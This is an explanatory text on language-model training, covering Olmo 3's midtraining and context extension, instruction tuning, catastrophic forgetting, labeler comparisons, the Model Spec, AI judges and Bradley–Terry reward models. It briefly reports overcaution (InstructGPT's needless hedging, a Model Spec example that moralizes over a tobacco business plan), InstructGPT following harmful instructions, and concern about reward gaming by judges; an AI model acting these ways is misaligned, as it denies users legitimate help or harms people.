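A model is hard to judge partway through pretraining because a high learning rate keeps its parameters moving around, which makes it look worse than it would after the rate came down. With the 7-billion-parameter model, a team can lower the rate to zero at intervals and test the result. This takes too much compute for the larger model, so Ettinger and colleagues instead averaged the parameters of four of its checkpoints, taken 1,000 steps apart.

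### Midtraining

To test a candidate source for Olmo 3's midtraining, the team typically trained a checkpoint on 5 billion tokens from that source and 5 billion from the web, then compared it with a checkpoint trained on 10 billion web tokens. Promising sources went into five rounds of full-length trials. The team also gave the resulting models brief instruction tuning to check that improvements would persist through the next stage.

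Choosing the data mixture involves trade-offs. A version full of mathematics, code and reasoning scored 60.8 on the team's mathematics tests and 65.9 on a group of tests of reading, recall and sentence completion. A version built around questions and general text scored 27.5 on mathematics and 72.5 on the other group. The final mixture scored 57.3 on mathematics, close to the better of the two versions, and 73.1 on the other group, slightly above both.

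Formatting can matter as much as content. When the team included the special markers that separate chat turns, the base model began writing them in its answers. Its score on the GSM8K word problems fell from 49 to zero, mainly because the grading program could no longer find the answers. The team replaced the markers with blank lines between messages.

The larger model's two midtraining runs used different random seeds, and averaging their parameters produced a better model than either. The averaged model scored 69.7 in mathematics, compared with 66.8 and 65.4 for the separate runs. The table gives the larger model's scores, out of 100, after each stage of base-model training.

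| Tests | Pretraining | Midtraining | Long-context extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 48.4 | 69.7 | 61.4 |
| Code | 29.8 | 39.7 | 39.7 |
| Multiple choice, science and medicine | 72.3 | 75.6 | 74.3 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 80.6 | 85.7 | 85.6 |
| Reading, recall and sentence completion | 76.1 | 79.4 | 79.7 |

Each midtraining run used less than 2% as many tokens as pretraining, so a gain of 21 points in mathematics is remarkable. Some of the gain probably came from practice for these particular tests. The midtraining text included new problems modeled on the training questions of MATH, one of the three benchmarks in the mathematics score. On that score, the finished base model beat Marin 32B, another fully open model, by 12.6 points. On a separate mathematics benchmark that the team didn't use until release, it led by only 2.9 points.

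### Extending the context

Training on long sequences takes a lot of computation, so developers usually leave it until late in base-model training. In Olmo 3, three of every four layers attend only to the most recent 4,096 tokens, which reduces computation. The remaining layers can use the whole context, and the team rescaled how these layers represent a token's position.

About a third of the text in this stage came from long documents, mostly scientific papers, and the rest from the midtraining mixture. In an early trial with the proportions reversed, scores on ordinary short tasks fell by 2.5 points, compared with 0.8 for the proportions the team chose. Even so, the larger model lost 8 points in mathematics during the stage.

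A model that accepts a long text doesn't necessarily use all of it well. On RULER, which includes tasks such as finding a sentence hidden in a long document, the larger model scored 96.1 with 4,000 tokens of text and 79.7 with 65,000.

### Testing a base model

A base model may not answer a direct question, so developers test it in other ways. They measure its loss on text they kept out of training. On multiple-choice tests, they can compare the probabilities the model assigns to each answer. For tasks that require writing, they usually include a few solved examples in the prompt.

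Small experimental models often do no better than chance on hard tests, so their scores can't show which training data helped. Ettinger and colleagues therefore measured the probability of the correct answer, expressed in bits per byte. For example, a five-byte answer with a probability of 1/32 takes 5 bits, or 1 bit per byte. If better data raises the probability to 1/4, the figure falls to 0.4. Accuracy would stay at zero if the model still preferred a wrong answer, but bits per byte would show the improvement. Dividing by bytes also makes models with different tokenizers easier to compare.

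The team grouped 43 tests by the abilities they measure and removed some that were too noisy. Yes-or-no tests were especially unreliable because models tended to switch between mostly answering yes and mostly answering no.

Putting solved examples in the prompt became standard after GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, compared three kinds of prompt. Zero-shot prompts contained only an instruction, one-shot prompts added one example, and few-shot prompts typically added 10 to 100. A few-shot prompt for translation might read "sea: mer, dog: chien, bread:", and the model should continue with "pain".

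A model can learn from examples in its context without any change to its parameters, which researchers call in-context learning. What it learns lasts only as long as the examples remain in its context. Ordinary text probably helps models develop this ability, because it is full of glossaries, tables and lists in which each entry follows the pattern of the earlier ones.

Across 42 benchmarks, few-shot scores rose faster with model size than zero-shot scores. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from real searches, GPT-3 answered 14.6% correctly with no examples and 29.9% with 64 examples, according to figures that Hoffmann and colleagues collected. A low zero-shot score may therefore mean only that the model hasn't recognized the task.

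### What a low loss does not guarantee

The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it can fall while a particular skill gets worse. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large and varied collection of text, but it did worse on college mathematics and formal logic. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that some of Chinchilla's advantage in prediction may have come from test passages in its larger training set.

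A model that predicts text better isn't necessarily more polite or truthful. Hoffmann and colleagues generated 25,000 passages from Chinchilla without a prompt and scored them with an automatic toxicity detector. The average score was 0.087, negligibly different from Gopher's 0.081. Chinchilla did improve on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, from Gopher's 29.5% to 43.6% without examples in the prompt, but it still got most of the questions wrong. A model that predicts people's text well gives a high probability to false statements they often repeat.

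A low loss also doesn't make a model do what a user asks. More pretraining on the same kind of text could make continuations like GPT-3's reply about the moon landing even more convincing without making them more helpful.

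## Instruction tuning on written demonstrations

Instruction tuning trains a base model further on requests paired with good responses. The model still learns by predicting the next token, as in pretraining. Only the training text and the choice of which tokens count toward the loss are different. Because an answer follows every request in this text, the model learns to answer a request instead of writing more requests.

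### The chat template and the masked loss

A chat model reads a conversation as one sequence of tokens, so the developer has to mark who wrote each part. A chat template does this with special tokens that don't occur in ordinary text. Suppose a demonstration consists of the question "What is the capital of Peru?" and the answer "Lima." The template turns it into a marker that opens the user's turn, the question, a marker that opens the assistant's turn, the answer, and a marker that ends the answer. Longer conversations repeat the pattern. A system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions, has its own marker and usually comes first.

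The model reads the whole sequence, but the loss is usually averaged over only the assistant's tokens. It is otherwise the same as in pretraining. The example has three such tokens: "Lima", the period and the end marker. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, their losses are 0.69, 0.22 and 1.39, which average 0.77. The end marker has the highest loss here because a base model tends to keep writing. Training on that marker teaches the model to stop. When someone later uses the model, the program follows the user's message with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model writes until it produces the end marker.

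Without the mask, the seven or so tokens of the question would outnumber the three tokens of the answer, and much of the training would go into predicting what users write. For Rufus-Air, Chang and colleagues masked system messages, user messages and tool results, which left 27.0 billion of their 44.5 billion tokens in the loss. The response can include a reasoning model's written reasoning, as it did when *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B.

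Every counted token has the same weight, so long responses have more influence than short ones. General tool-use examples made up 39.6% of Rufus-Air's data but 14.2% of the counted tokens. Mathematics and multi-step coding tasks together made up 18.8% of the examples but 49.1% of the counted tokens.

### Where the demonstrations come from

Early instruction tuning reused academic datasets because they already contained correct answers. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Jason Wei and colleagues (2021) wrote about ten instruction templates for each of more than 60 datasets. A pair of sentences labeled "entailment", for example, could become a question about whether the second sentence follows from the first. The resulting model, FLAN, had 137 billion parameters and beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model was given examples in the prompt. T0, from Victor Sanh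 and colleagues (2021), used the same approach with a much smaller model and prompts from many contributors.

For InstructGPT, OpenAI instead paid labelers to write responses to about 13,000 prompts. At first the labelers had to write the prompts too, since customers rarely sent plain instructions to GPT-3. They made up tasks, wrote instructions with several worked examples, and based other prompts on uses that people on OpenAI's waiting list had described. Later prompts came from customers trying early versions of InstructGPT.

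Ouyang and colleagues trained on these demonstrations for 16 epochs, or passes through the data. The loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise after the first epoch, which is normally a sign to stop, but further epochs improved both the reward model's scores and people's ratings. This is probably because the loss measures how well the model predicts one labeler's exact wording, while a person may be just as happy with a different answer. The team therefore chose the final version by its reward-model score.

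To compare the two kinds of data, the team also trained one GPT-3 model on about a million examples from FLAN and another on about a million from T0. Labelers preferred InstructGPT's responses to the FLAN model's 78% of the time and to the T0 model's 79%. Ouyang and colleagues give two reasons. Academic datasets favor tasks that are easy to score automatically, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. The academic datasets also lacked the variety of real users' requests.

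InstructGPT was also trained with reinforcement learning, so those two percentages don't isolate the effect of the demonstrations. In a fairer comparison, against the version that had only instruction tuning, the FLAN model won 29.8% of the time and the T0 model 26.8%, so the labelers' demonstrations had a clear advantage on their own. However, the test prompts came from the same kind of customers as the training prompts, which favored OpenAI's data.

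Paying people to write answers is slow and expensive, so researchers soon had models write them. In *Self-Instruct* (2022), Yizhong Wang and colleagues started with 175 tasks written by people. They showed GPT-3 a few at a time, had it invent more tasks and answer them, and discarded new tasks too similar to existing ones. This produced about 52,000 instructions. Of the 200 the team checked, only 54% had a valid instruction, input and output. Training GPT-3 on this data still raised its score by 33 points on unfamiliar tasks.

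In 2023, Rohan Taori and colleagues at Stanford used a similar method for Alpaca. They generated 52,000 examples with a stronger OpenAI model for less than $500 and used them to train Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. In a small blind comparison, Alpaca won 90 times and the OpenAI model won 89 times.

Model-written responses are now normal in open projects. For Olmo 3 Think 32B, Ettinger and colleagues used two open reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, to write many of the responses. Some prompts appear up to 16 times with different solutions. For code, the team used GPT-4.1 to write test cases and kept only the solutions that passed. Of the 2.25 million examples, about 42% cover mathematics and science, 30% cover code, and only about 4% use prompts from ordinary chat.

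The team also removed unfinished reasoning, excessive repetition and responses that mentioned other AI developers. Without that last filter, a model trained on another model's answers might introduce itself by the wrong name. The prompts include 290 about Olmo's identity. Training lasted two epochs, and the final model's parameters were the average of those from two runs with different learning rates.

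Rufus-Air's data is larger still, with 9.01 million examples from 17 public collections. Chang and colleagues wrote no new responses, but many of the collections contained responses from other models.

### Does it teach format or ability?

Researchers disagree about how much a model learns at this stage. In *LIMA* (2023), Chunting Zhou and colleagues argued that a model gets almost all of its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that instruction tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use. They trained a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, 250 of which they wrote themselves. On 300 test prompts, people rated its answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, increasing the number of examples from a question-and-answer site up to 16-fold didn't improve the ratings.

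Other results fit this view. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026), an overview for engineers, describes an experiment in which training on selected conversations improved a model's chat scores but hardly changed its score on the MMLU exam. In another, training on 9,000 conversations produced a better chatbot than training on 450,000 examples from a public instruction collection. InstructGPT could also follow some instructions in other languages, although more than 96% of its training data was in English. This is easier to explain if the model already had these abilities and training taught it when to use them.

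Chang and colleagues, by contrast, call instruction tuning "a capability-building stage, not a warm-up". They compared Rufus-Air after instruction tuning alone with GLM-4.5-Air, another developer's finished model, which was made from the same base model but had also been through reinforcement learning. Rufus-Air scored higher on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition (90.8 against 84.2) and on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions (57.8 against 33.6), but lower on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions (68.2 against 73.9).

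These results show that the choice of demonstrations matters a great deal, but not how much of the model's ability is new. To find out, Chang and colleagues would have needed to compare the model with its base version, using prompts that brought out what the base version could do. The model's test scores stopped improving during the first of three epochs, though the training loss kept falling. They continued with a checkpoint from about halfway through the run.

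Ettinger and colleagues provide evidence for both views. They trained models on a basic set of 100,000 reasoning examples, then added up to 100,000 examples of one kind at a time. The table shows some of the scores. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

| Training data | MMLU exam | MATH | Code (HumanEval) | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
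| Basic set | 52.4 | 74.6 | 35.4 | 35.7 |
| With precise instructions added | 64.1 | 74.5 | 25.0 | 70.4 |
| With checked reasoning problems added | 66.5 | 82.0 | 39.6 | 53.4 |
| With ordinary chat added | 58.3 | 74.0 | 28.7 | 48.8 |

Adding examples with precise instructions raised the MMLU score by almost 12 points, although these examples aren't designed to teach the exam's subjects. The model probably became better at giving answers in the required form. Adding more reasoning problems raised the mathematics score, which is consistent with the model learning to solve problems. Some additions made the model worse at code.

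Much of the disagreement arises because studies measure different things. LIMA's judges rated answers to general requests, for which a good base model may mostly need to learn the right style. Long mathematical solutions and tool use require many correct steps in a row, so developers have more reason to supply millions of examples. A thousand demonstrations can be enough to make a model pleasant to talk to, but there is no good evidence that they are enough for these harder tasks.

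### Copying the style without the knowledge

Training a model on a stronger model's output can teach it to imitate the stronger model's style without giving it the same knowledge or skills. Arnav Gudibande and colleagues tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on different amounts of ChatGPT's output, up to 150 million tokens. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best model's responses as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and other skills that the imitation data didn't specifically cover, the models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT. Using a better base model helped more than adding imitation data.

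The crowdworkers often missed factual errors in answers that were fluent, confident and well organized. The same problem limits the conclusions that can be drawn from Alpaca's near tie with its teacher. A developer can detect this failure by running tests with known answers alongside the preference ratings, and should suspect it when only the ratings improve.

Training on more demonstrations can also stop helping. After Olmo 3 Think had finished instruction tuning, Ettinger and colleagues trained it further on reasoning written by Qwen3 32B, a strong open model, and its performance got worse.

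Another weakness comes from the training loss. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, compare instruction tuning to behavior cloning, which trains a robot or other system to copy an expert's actions. The model is trained to predict each token after a correct beginning, but in use it has to continue from its own text, including any mistakes. If a model had a 1% chance of going wrong at each of 200 steps and could never recover, it would finish correctly about 13% of the time. Real models can sometimes correct themselves, but error-free demonstrations give them little practice at it.

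### Training on unfamiliar facts

Demonstrations can also teach a model to make things up. If a labeler's answer contains a fact the model didn't learn in pretraining, training on that answer makes the model more likely to state something it has no basis for. The model may then learn to give specific answers whether or not it has learned the relevant facts.

Zorik Gekhman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked Google's PaLM 2 many factual questions, several times each, to find out which it could already answer correctly. They then trained it on sets of the same size with different proportions of facts it could already give and new ones. The model learned the new facts more slowly, and as it learned them, it became less accurate on other questions, including ones it had previously answered correctly. The team estimated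 by regression that learning a training set made up entirely of new facts would lower accuracy by about 8 percentage points.

Stopping early prevented most of the damage, because by then the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. This conflicts with Ouyang and colleagues' finding that training for many epochs improved people's ratings. A developer who keeps training because ratings are rising should check factual accuracy separately.

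### Forgetting under instruction tuning and reinforcement learning

Training on new examples can damage abilities the model already had, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Several experiments from 2025 found that supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the same procedure as instruction tuning, caused much more forgetting than reinforcement learning.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, used either SFT or reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use. They tried dozens of settings for each method and compared the best trade-offs between performance on the new task and on six older tests. Scores on the older tests hardly changed with reinforcement learning, but with SFT they fell as the model improved on the new task, most sharply when that task was mathematics.

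Their explanation is that reinforcement learning trains on the model's own responses, so it tends to find a solution close to what the model already does. SFT can pull the model toward any text a developer supplies. In their language-model runs, the KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task explained 71% of the variation in forgetting, and 96% in a small image-recognition experiment. In the image experiment, they also worked out which correct labels would move the model least. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which suggests that the training data matters more than the algorithm.

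Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Retaining by Doing*, using Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. They ran SFT on correct responses written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and reinforcement learning with GRPO, which compares several of the model's own responses to each prompt. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most cases. SFT caused much less forgetting when the model generated fresh training responses at the start of each epoch, but generating them only once, before training, wasn't enough.

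A year later, Joshi, Srebro and Malach repeated some of these experiments with a lower learning rate and smaller batches. Their paper, *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026), showed that much of the forgetting came from the training settings. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points. "Other tests" is the average change on five tests the model wasn't trained for.

| Method | Gain from training on MMLU | Other tests | Gain from training on IFEval | Other tests |
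|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, Chen and colleagues | 11.1 | −38.5 | 25.2 | −27.8 |
| GRPO, Chen and colleagues | 14.6 | +0.2 | 18.4 | −3.4 |
| SFT, repeated by Joshi and colleagues | 9.3 | −33.0 | 22.6 | −25.9 |
| SFT with lower learning rate and smaller batches | 12.1 | +0.6 | 18.2 | −1.6 |
| GRPO, repeated by Joshi and colleagues | 12.0 | −1.2 | 21.4 | −2.0 |

On MMLU, changing two settings turned a 33-point loss into a gain of about half a point, and the model also learned the new task better. On IFEval, the gentler settings prevented most of the forgetting but reduced the improvement. Reinforcement learning kept an advantage in other cases. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on MMLU, GRPO gained 8.7 points and lost only 0.1 on the other tests, while the better SFT run gained 6.2 and lost 2.7.

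On-policy training, which means learning from the model's current responses, also helped with US bar exam questions. Joshi and colleagues compared SFT with a method in which the model writes its own answer while a copy that can see the demonstration guides it token by token. This method gained 26.7 points on the bar exam questions and lost 5.4 on older tests, while SFT gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. So on-policy training makes forgetting easier to avoid, though it isn't necessary to avoid severe forgetting.

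The effects of fine-tuning also depend on the choice of demonstrations. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traced most of the forgetting to tokens that contradicted the model's confident predictions. Leaving these tokens out of the loss nearly eliminated forgetting on its benchmarks. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), demonstrations from a Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in another Qwen model. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) found that SFT could generalize to new tasks as well as reinforcement learning did, given enough examples from a suitable source.

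The KL explanation is also incomplete. Chen and colleagues found that the relationship between KL divergence and forgetting didn't always hold in their experiments. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that KL divergence didn't fully predict forgetting in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. SFT taught that model the new task faster but disrupted more of its existing circuits, the groups of components that work together on a task.

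Most of these experiments trained a finished chat model on one narrow task, which is harsher than ordinary instruction tuning on a broad mixture. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, examined models released by developers. They checked individual questions because an average score can stay the same while a model loses some facts and gains others. Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, with the largest losses in questions about culture and general knowledge, and substantial gains in mathematics. A model that answers a question wrongly after training may still have the knowledge but be less likely to produce it.

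Developers can't rely on the training loss to detect forgetting. Joshi and colleagues found no clear difference in the loss, or in how far the parameters had moved, between runs that caused severe forgetting and runs that didn't. They had to test the older abilities directly. Scores fell most on tests where the model had to write a response, such as code or mathematics, so multiple-choice tests alone could miss the damage. A small set of tests was enough to choose good settings, though. Using only MMLU, MATH and a test of harmful requests, the team picked the same settings for two further tasks as it had with all nine groups of tests.

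## Collecting comparisons and training a reward model

A demonstration shows the model one good answer but not how other answers compare with it. For RLHF, developers therefore also ask people to compare several answers to the same prompt. Comparing answers is often easier than writing them, since someone who can't write a good sonnet may still be able to tell which of two is better. A reward model trained on these comparisons can then score answers that nobody has read, which is necessary because reinforcement learning produces far more text than people could grade.

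### How InstructGPT's labelers ranked responses

OpenAI hired its roughly 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. Ouyang and colleagues screened candidates by measuring how often they agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which responses were better, looking for about 75% agreement. They also graded candidates' own answers to delicate prompts, looking for a 6 out of 7. Because they could not legally hire by demographic group, they asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech.

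In each task, a labeler saw a prompt and four to nine responses, most of them from instruction-tuned models. The labeler rated each response from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. The labeler then ranked all the responses, marking those of similar quality as ties. Ranking four responses produces 6 comparisons and ranking nine produces 36, so the 33,000 training prompts produced about 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons before the team dropped the ties.

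The labelers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. The team also hired a second group, from the same companies but without the screening test, to see whether the results would hold for people who had not produced training data. This group agreed 77.3% of the time, so the screening doesn't seem to have made labelers more consistent. To save money, the team had only one person label most comparisons, so nobody knows whether a second labeler would have made the same choices.

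### Who the labelers were

Nineteen of the labelers answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, none was 65 or older, and almost 90% had a university degree.

Ouyang and colleagues don't say what the labelers earned. In the survey, 17 of the 19 agreed that their pay was fair and the other two were neutral. Six found the work repetitive, and all 19 were glad they had done it. But the labelers worked for the people who ran the survey, and about half the team didn't answer it.

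In January 2023, *TIME* reported much harsher conditions on another OpenAI project. Workers in Kenya employed by the outsourcing company Sama had labeled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to train a filter that detects such text. They took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour, and some said the work had scarred them mentally. They were not ranking chatbot answers, so their experience doesn't show how InstructGPT's labelers were treated, but a chat system can depend on both kinds of work.

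The preferences of researchers and customers also counted. Researchers wrote the labelers' instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. Customers supplied most of the prompts, and for much of the project OpenAI chose those customers from a waitlist. The first people on it were OpenAI employees, which tilted the group toward the company's networks. Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned the model to this group, not to human values in general. The second group of labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first did. That is some evidence that the model hadn't merely learned the tastes of a few individuals, but both groups came from the same companies.

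Shibani Santurkar and colleagues (2023) looked for signs of these influences in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They gave nine language models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from US opinion polls and compared the answers with those of 60 demographic groups. Base models tended to answer like people with lower incomes and moderate politics. OpenAI's models trained with human feedback answered more like liberal, well-educated people with high incomes, and matched people over 65 poorly. The shift partly fits the age and education of InstructGPT's labelers, but the demonstrations and instructions could also have caused it.

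ChatGPT's users now provide feedback as well. They can give a response a thumbs up or down, and by January 2024 they came from 193 countries, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). ChatGPT also sometimes shows a user two responses and asks which is better. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presumes that OpenAI uses the answers to train later reward models. These users are far more varied than 40 contractors, but they choose when to respond, so those who give feedback may not be typical of all users.

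### The rules behind the judgments

InstructGPT's labelers followed written instructions that prioritized helpfulness to the user when they ranked responses for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness when they judged the finished models. Ouyang and colleagues explain that training a model to refuse requests would have required difficult design decisions, which they left for later, while the final evaluation reflected what they really cared about.

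The reward model learned only the first set of priorities. If a user asked for a persuasive article about a fake cure, a fluent article could rank first in the training data but last in the final evaluation. The finished models followed most harmful instructions. When told to be as biased as possible, they wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size.

The researchers told labelers to reward responses that admitted uncertainty, and they suspect this made InstructGPT hedge too much. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could predict the result accurately, and listed the cannonball's size, weight and density among the many factors involved.

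OpenAI now publishes the Model Spec, a general account of how its models should behave. When OpenAI released the first version in 2024, it said it intended researchers and data labelers to use the document as a guide. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the document contains hard rules and defaults. No user or developer can override a hard rule, such as the one against helping someone build a bomb. A default applies when nobody has asked for anything else. The model can adjust its tone to the context without being told, but it should depart from truthfulness or objectivity only when someone explicitly asks it to.

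The Spec also contains short examples, usually with one response that follows the rules and one that breaks them. In one, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The good response provides the plan, while the bad one first raises ethical questions about the business. A labeler could use this pair as a guide for ranking responses to other legal requests where the user didn't ask for a moral judgment.

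On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Spec around five values: being faithful to what people intend, keeping harm low, being honest and open, helping people make their own choices, and taking care over the work and those it affects. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company made the change because more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company dropped most of the detailed style rules so that style could adapt to what people prefer. It kept objectivity as a strong default, so the model shouldn't take a side just because it guesses the user would like to hear it.

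Broad values leave more to the judgment of the person or model applying them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't show what to do in difficult cases. Mowshowitz considers the new version otherwise similar to the old one, but objects to the removal of passages about loving humanity and being curious, which OpenAI had treated as matters of style.

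Publishing a rule also doesn't guarantee that models will follow it. OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behavior up to three months ahead of its current models. OpenAI acknowledges that training can accidentally teach the wrong thing, that no training set covers every situation, and that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons. The Spec doesn't describe the training method, so outsiders can't tell from it how a given rule affects the reward.

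### AI judges

Once the rules are in writing, a language model can apply them in place of a labeler. Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tried this in *Constitutional AI* (2022), using 16 short principles about avoiding harm. A model answered harmful requests, criticized each answer using one of the principles, and rewrote it. The team fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers. This model then wrote two answers to each request, and another model chose between them according to a principle. The label was the probability the second model gave each answer, so it could record a preference of 80% to 20% instead of an outright win.

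This produced about 183,000 comparisons for harmlessness. The team trained a single reward model on these and about 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness. Crowdworkers judged the final model less harmful than one trained on human labels for harmlessness, and it gave fewer evasive answers. With too much training, though, it began adding stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The method also still relied on human judgment, because the researchers had chosen the principles, by their own account in a fairly ad hoc way.

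In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google compared AI and human feedback more directly. They trained one model to summarize text using AI comparisons and another using human ones. People preferred the AI-feedback model's summaries to those of the instruction-tuned model 71% of the time. For the human-feedback model, the figure was 73%. When people compared summaries from the two trained models, neither model had an advantage.

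AI judges also agree with people fairly often. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2023), Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons where neither side declared a tie, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. But when the team swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 kept the same verdict only 65% of the time. To guard against this, *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test of reward models on legal questions, runs every generative judge twice on each pair, with the order reversed the second time, and averages the results.

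Forty labelers have different habits, some of which cancel out in a large dataset, but a single judge model can repeat the same error in every comparison. The model may also pass on the preferences of the people whose feedback shaped it, so replacing labelers with a model still leaves open whose preferences count.

Many developers now give the judge a rubric, a list of specific requirements for a prompt. For a letter asking a landlord to fix a leak, the rubric might give 2 points for stating when the leak began, 1 for staying under 150 words and 1 for a polite tone. A polite letter of 200 words that gives the date would score 3 out of 4. The judge answers narrower questions than "Which is better?", and the developer can see why a response lost points. But a response gets no points for a quality the rubric leaves out.

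Chang and colleagues used a rubric-based judge to train Rufus-Air to follow instructions. The model's score on IFBench rose from 63.8 to 77.8 during that stage. This is good evidence that the method worked, because IFBench uses a program to check answers, so learning what the judge rewards is not enough to score well. The team saw no serious gaming of the reward. They were more worried about a judge that rates open-ended quality, where an answer can more easily earn a high score without being better.

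### From comparisons to scores

A reward model has to turn judgments about pairs into a separate score for each response. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives every item a positive strength p and assumes that a judge prefers A to B with probability

P(A preferred to B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B).

If A is three times as strong as B, the judge chooses A three times out of four. The output of a neural network can be negative, so developers let the network produce a score r and define the strength as p = eʳ. The probability becomes e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)), and dividing the top and bottom by e^(r_A) gives

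P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B).

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the two scores matters. Training looks for the parameters that make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. For one comparison, the loss is

L = −ln σ(r_w − r_l),

where r_w is the score of the response the labeler preferred and r_l is the score of the other.

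Suppose the preferred response has a score of 1.2 and the other has 0.2. The difference is 1, so the model gives the labeler's choice a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the labeler had chosen the other response, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. A gradient step moves the scores in proportion to the probability the model gave to the response the labeler rejected, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Comparisons that the model already predicts correctly and with confidence have little effect on it.

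The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that produces a single number after processing the prompt and the whole response. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters even for their policy with 175 billion. A larger reward model could reach a lower loss, but its training was less stable, and reinforcement learning would have required much more compute.

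### Training on a whole ranking

Suppose a labeler ranks four responses A, B, C and D, from best to worst, and the reward model currently gives them scores of 1.2, 0.2, 0.5 and −0.8. The ranking contains six comparisons:

| Preferred, other | Score difference | Probability of the labeler's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| A, C | 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| A, D | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
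| B, C | −0.3 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| B, D | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| C, D | 1.3 | 0.79 | 0.24 |

The average loss is 0.38. The model has B and C in the wrong order, and that one comparison accounts for more than a third of the total.

Ouyang and colleagues first tried shuffling the comparisons from all the rankings into one dataset. Each response then appeared in several training steps, three for a ranking of four and eight for a ranking of nine. The reward model overfitted after a single pass over the data, learning details of those responses that didn't help it judge new ones.

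The team solved this by treating all the comparisons from one prompt as a single batch element. The network scores each response once, and the loss, averaged over all pairs, contributes to one update. This saves computation, because nine responses need nine passes through the network instead of separate passes for each of 36 comparisons. Averaging also prevents a prompt with nine responses from counting six times as much as a prompt with four. Each batch contained 64 prompts and up to 2,304 comparisons. The team still trained for only one epoch, because further epochs quickly led to overfitting.

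The scores have no natural zero, because adding 10 to every score leaves the differences, and therefore the loss, unchanged. Before reinforcement learning, the team shifted the scores so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged zero. A positive score then meant that a response had scored above the average demonstration. The loss also never compares responses to different prompts, so if a poem scores 2 and a piece of code scores 1, people wouldn't necessarily consider the poem better work.

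### Testing a reward model

The basic test of a reward model is how often it gives the higher score to the response a person preferred, on comparisons it wasn't trained on. Guessing would be right half the time. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. The models predicted the choices of unseen labelers with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the labelers whose judgments they had trained on. Most of what they had learned therefore carried over to new labelers, at least those hired in the same way.

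The InstructGPT reward models predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler would have, since labelers agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. The models could still have improved. If every comparison were equally difficult and labelers judged independently, that agreement rate would mean each labeler sided with the majority about 84% of the time, so a reward model that always predicted the majority view would score about 84%.

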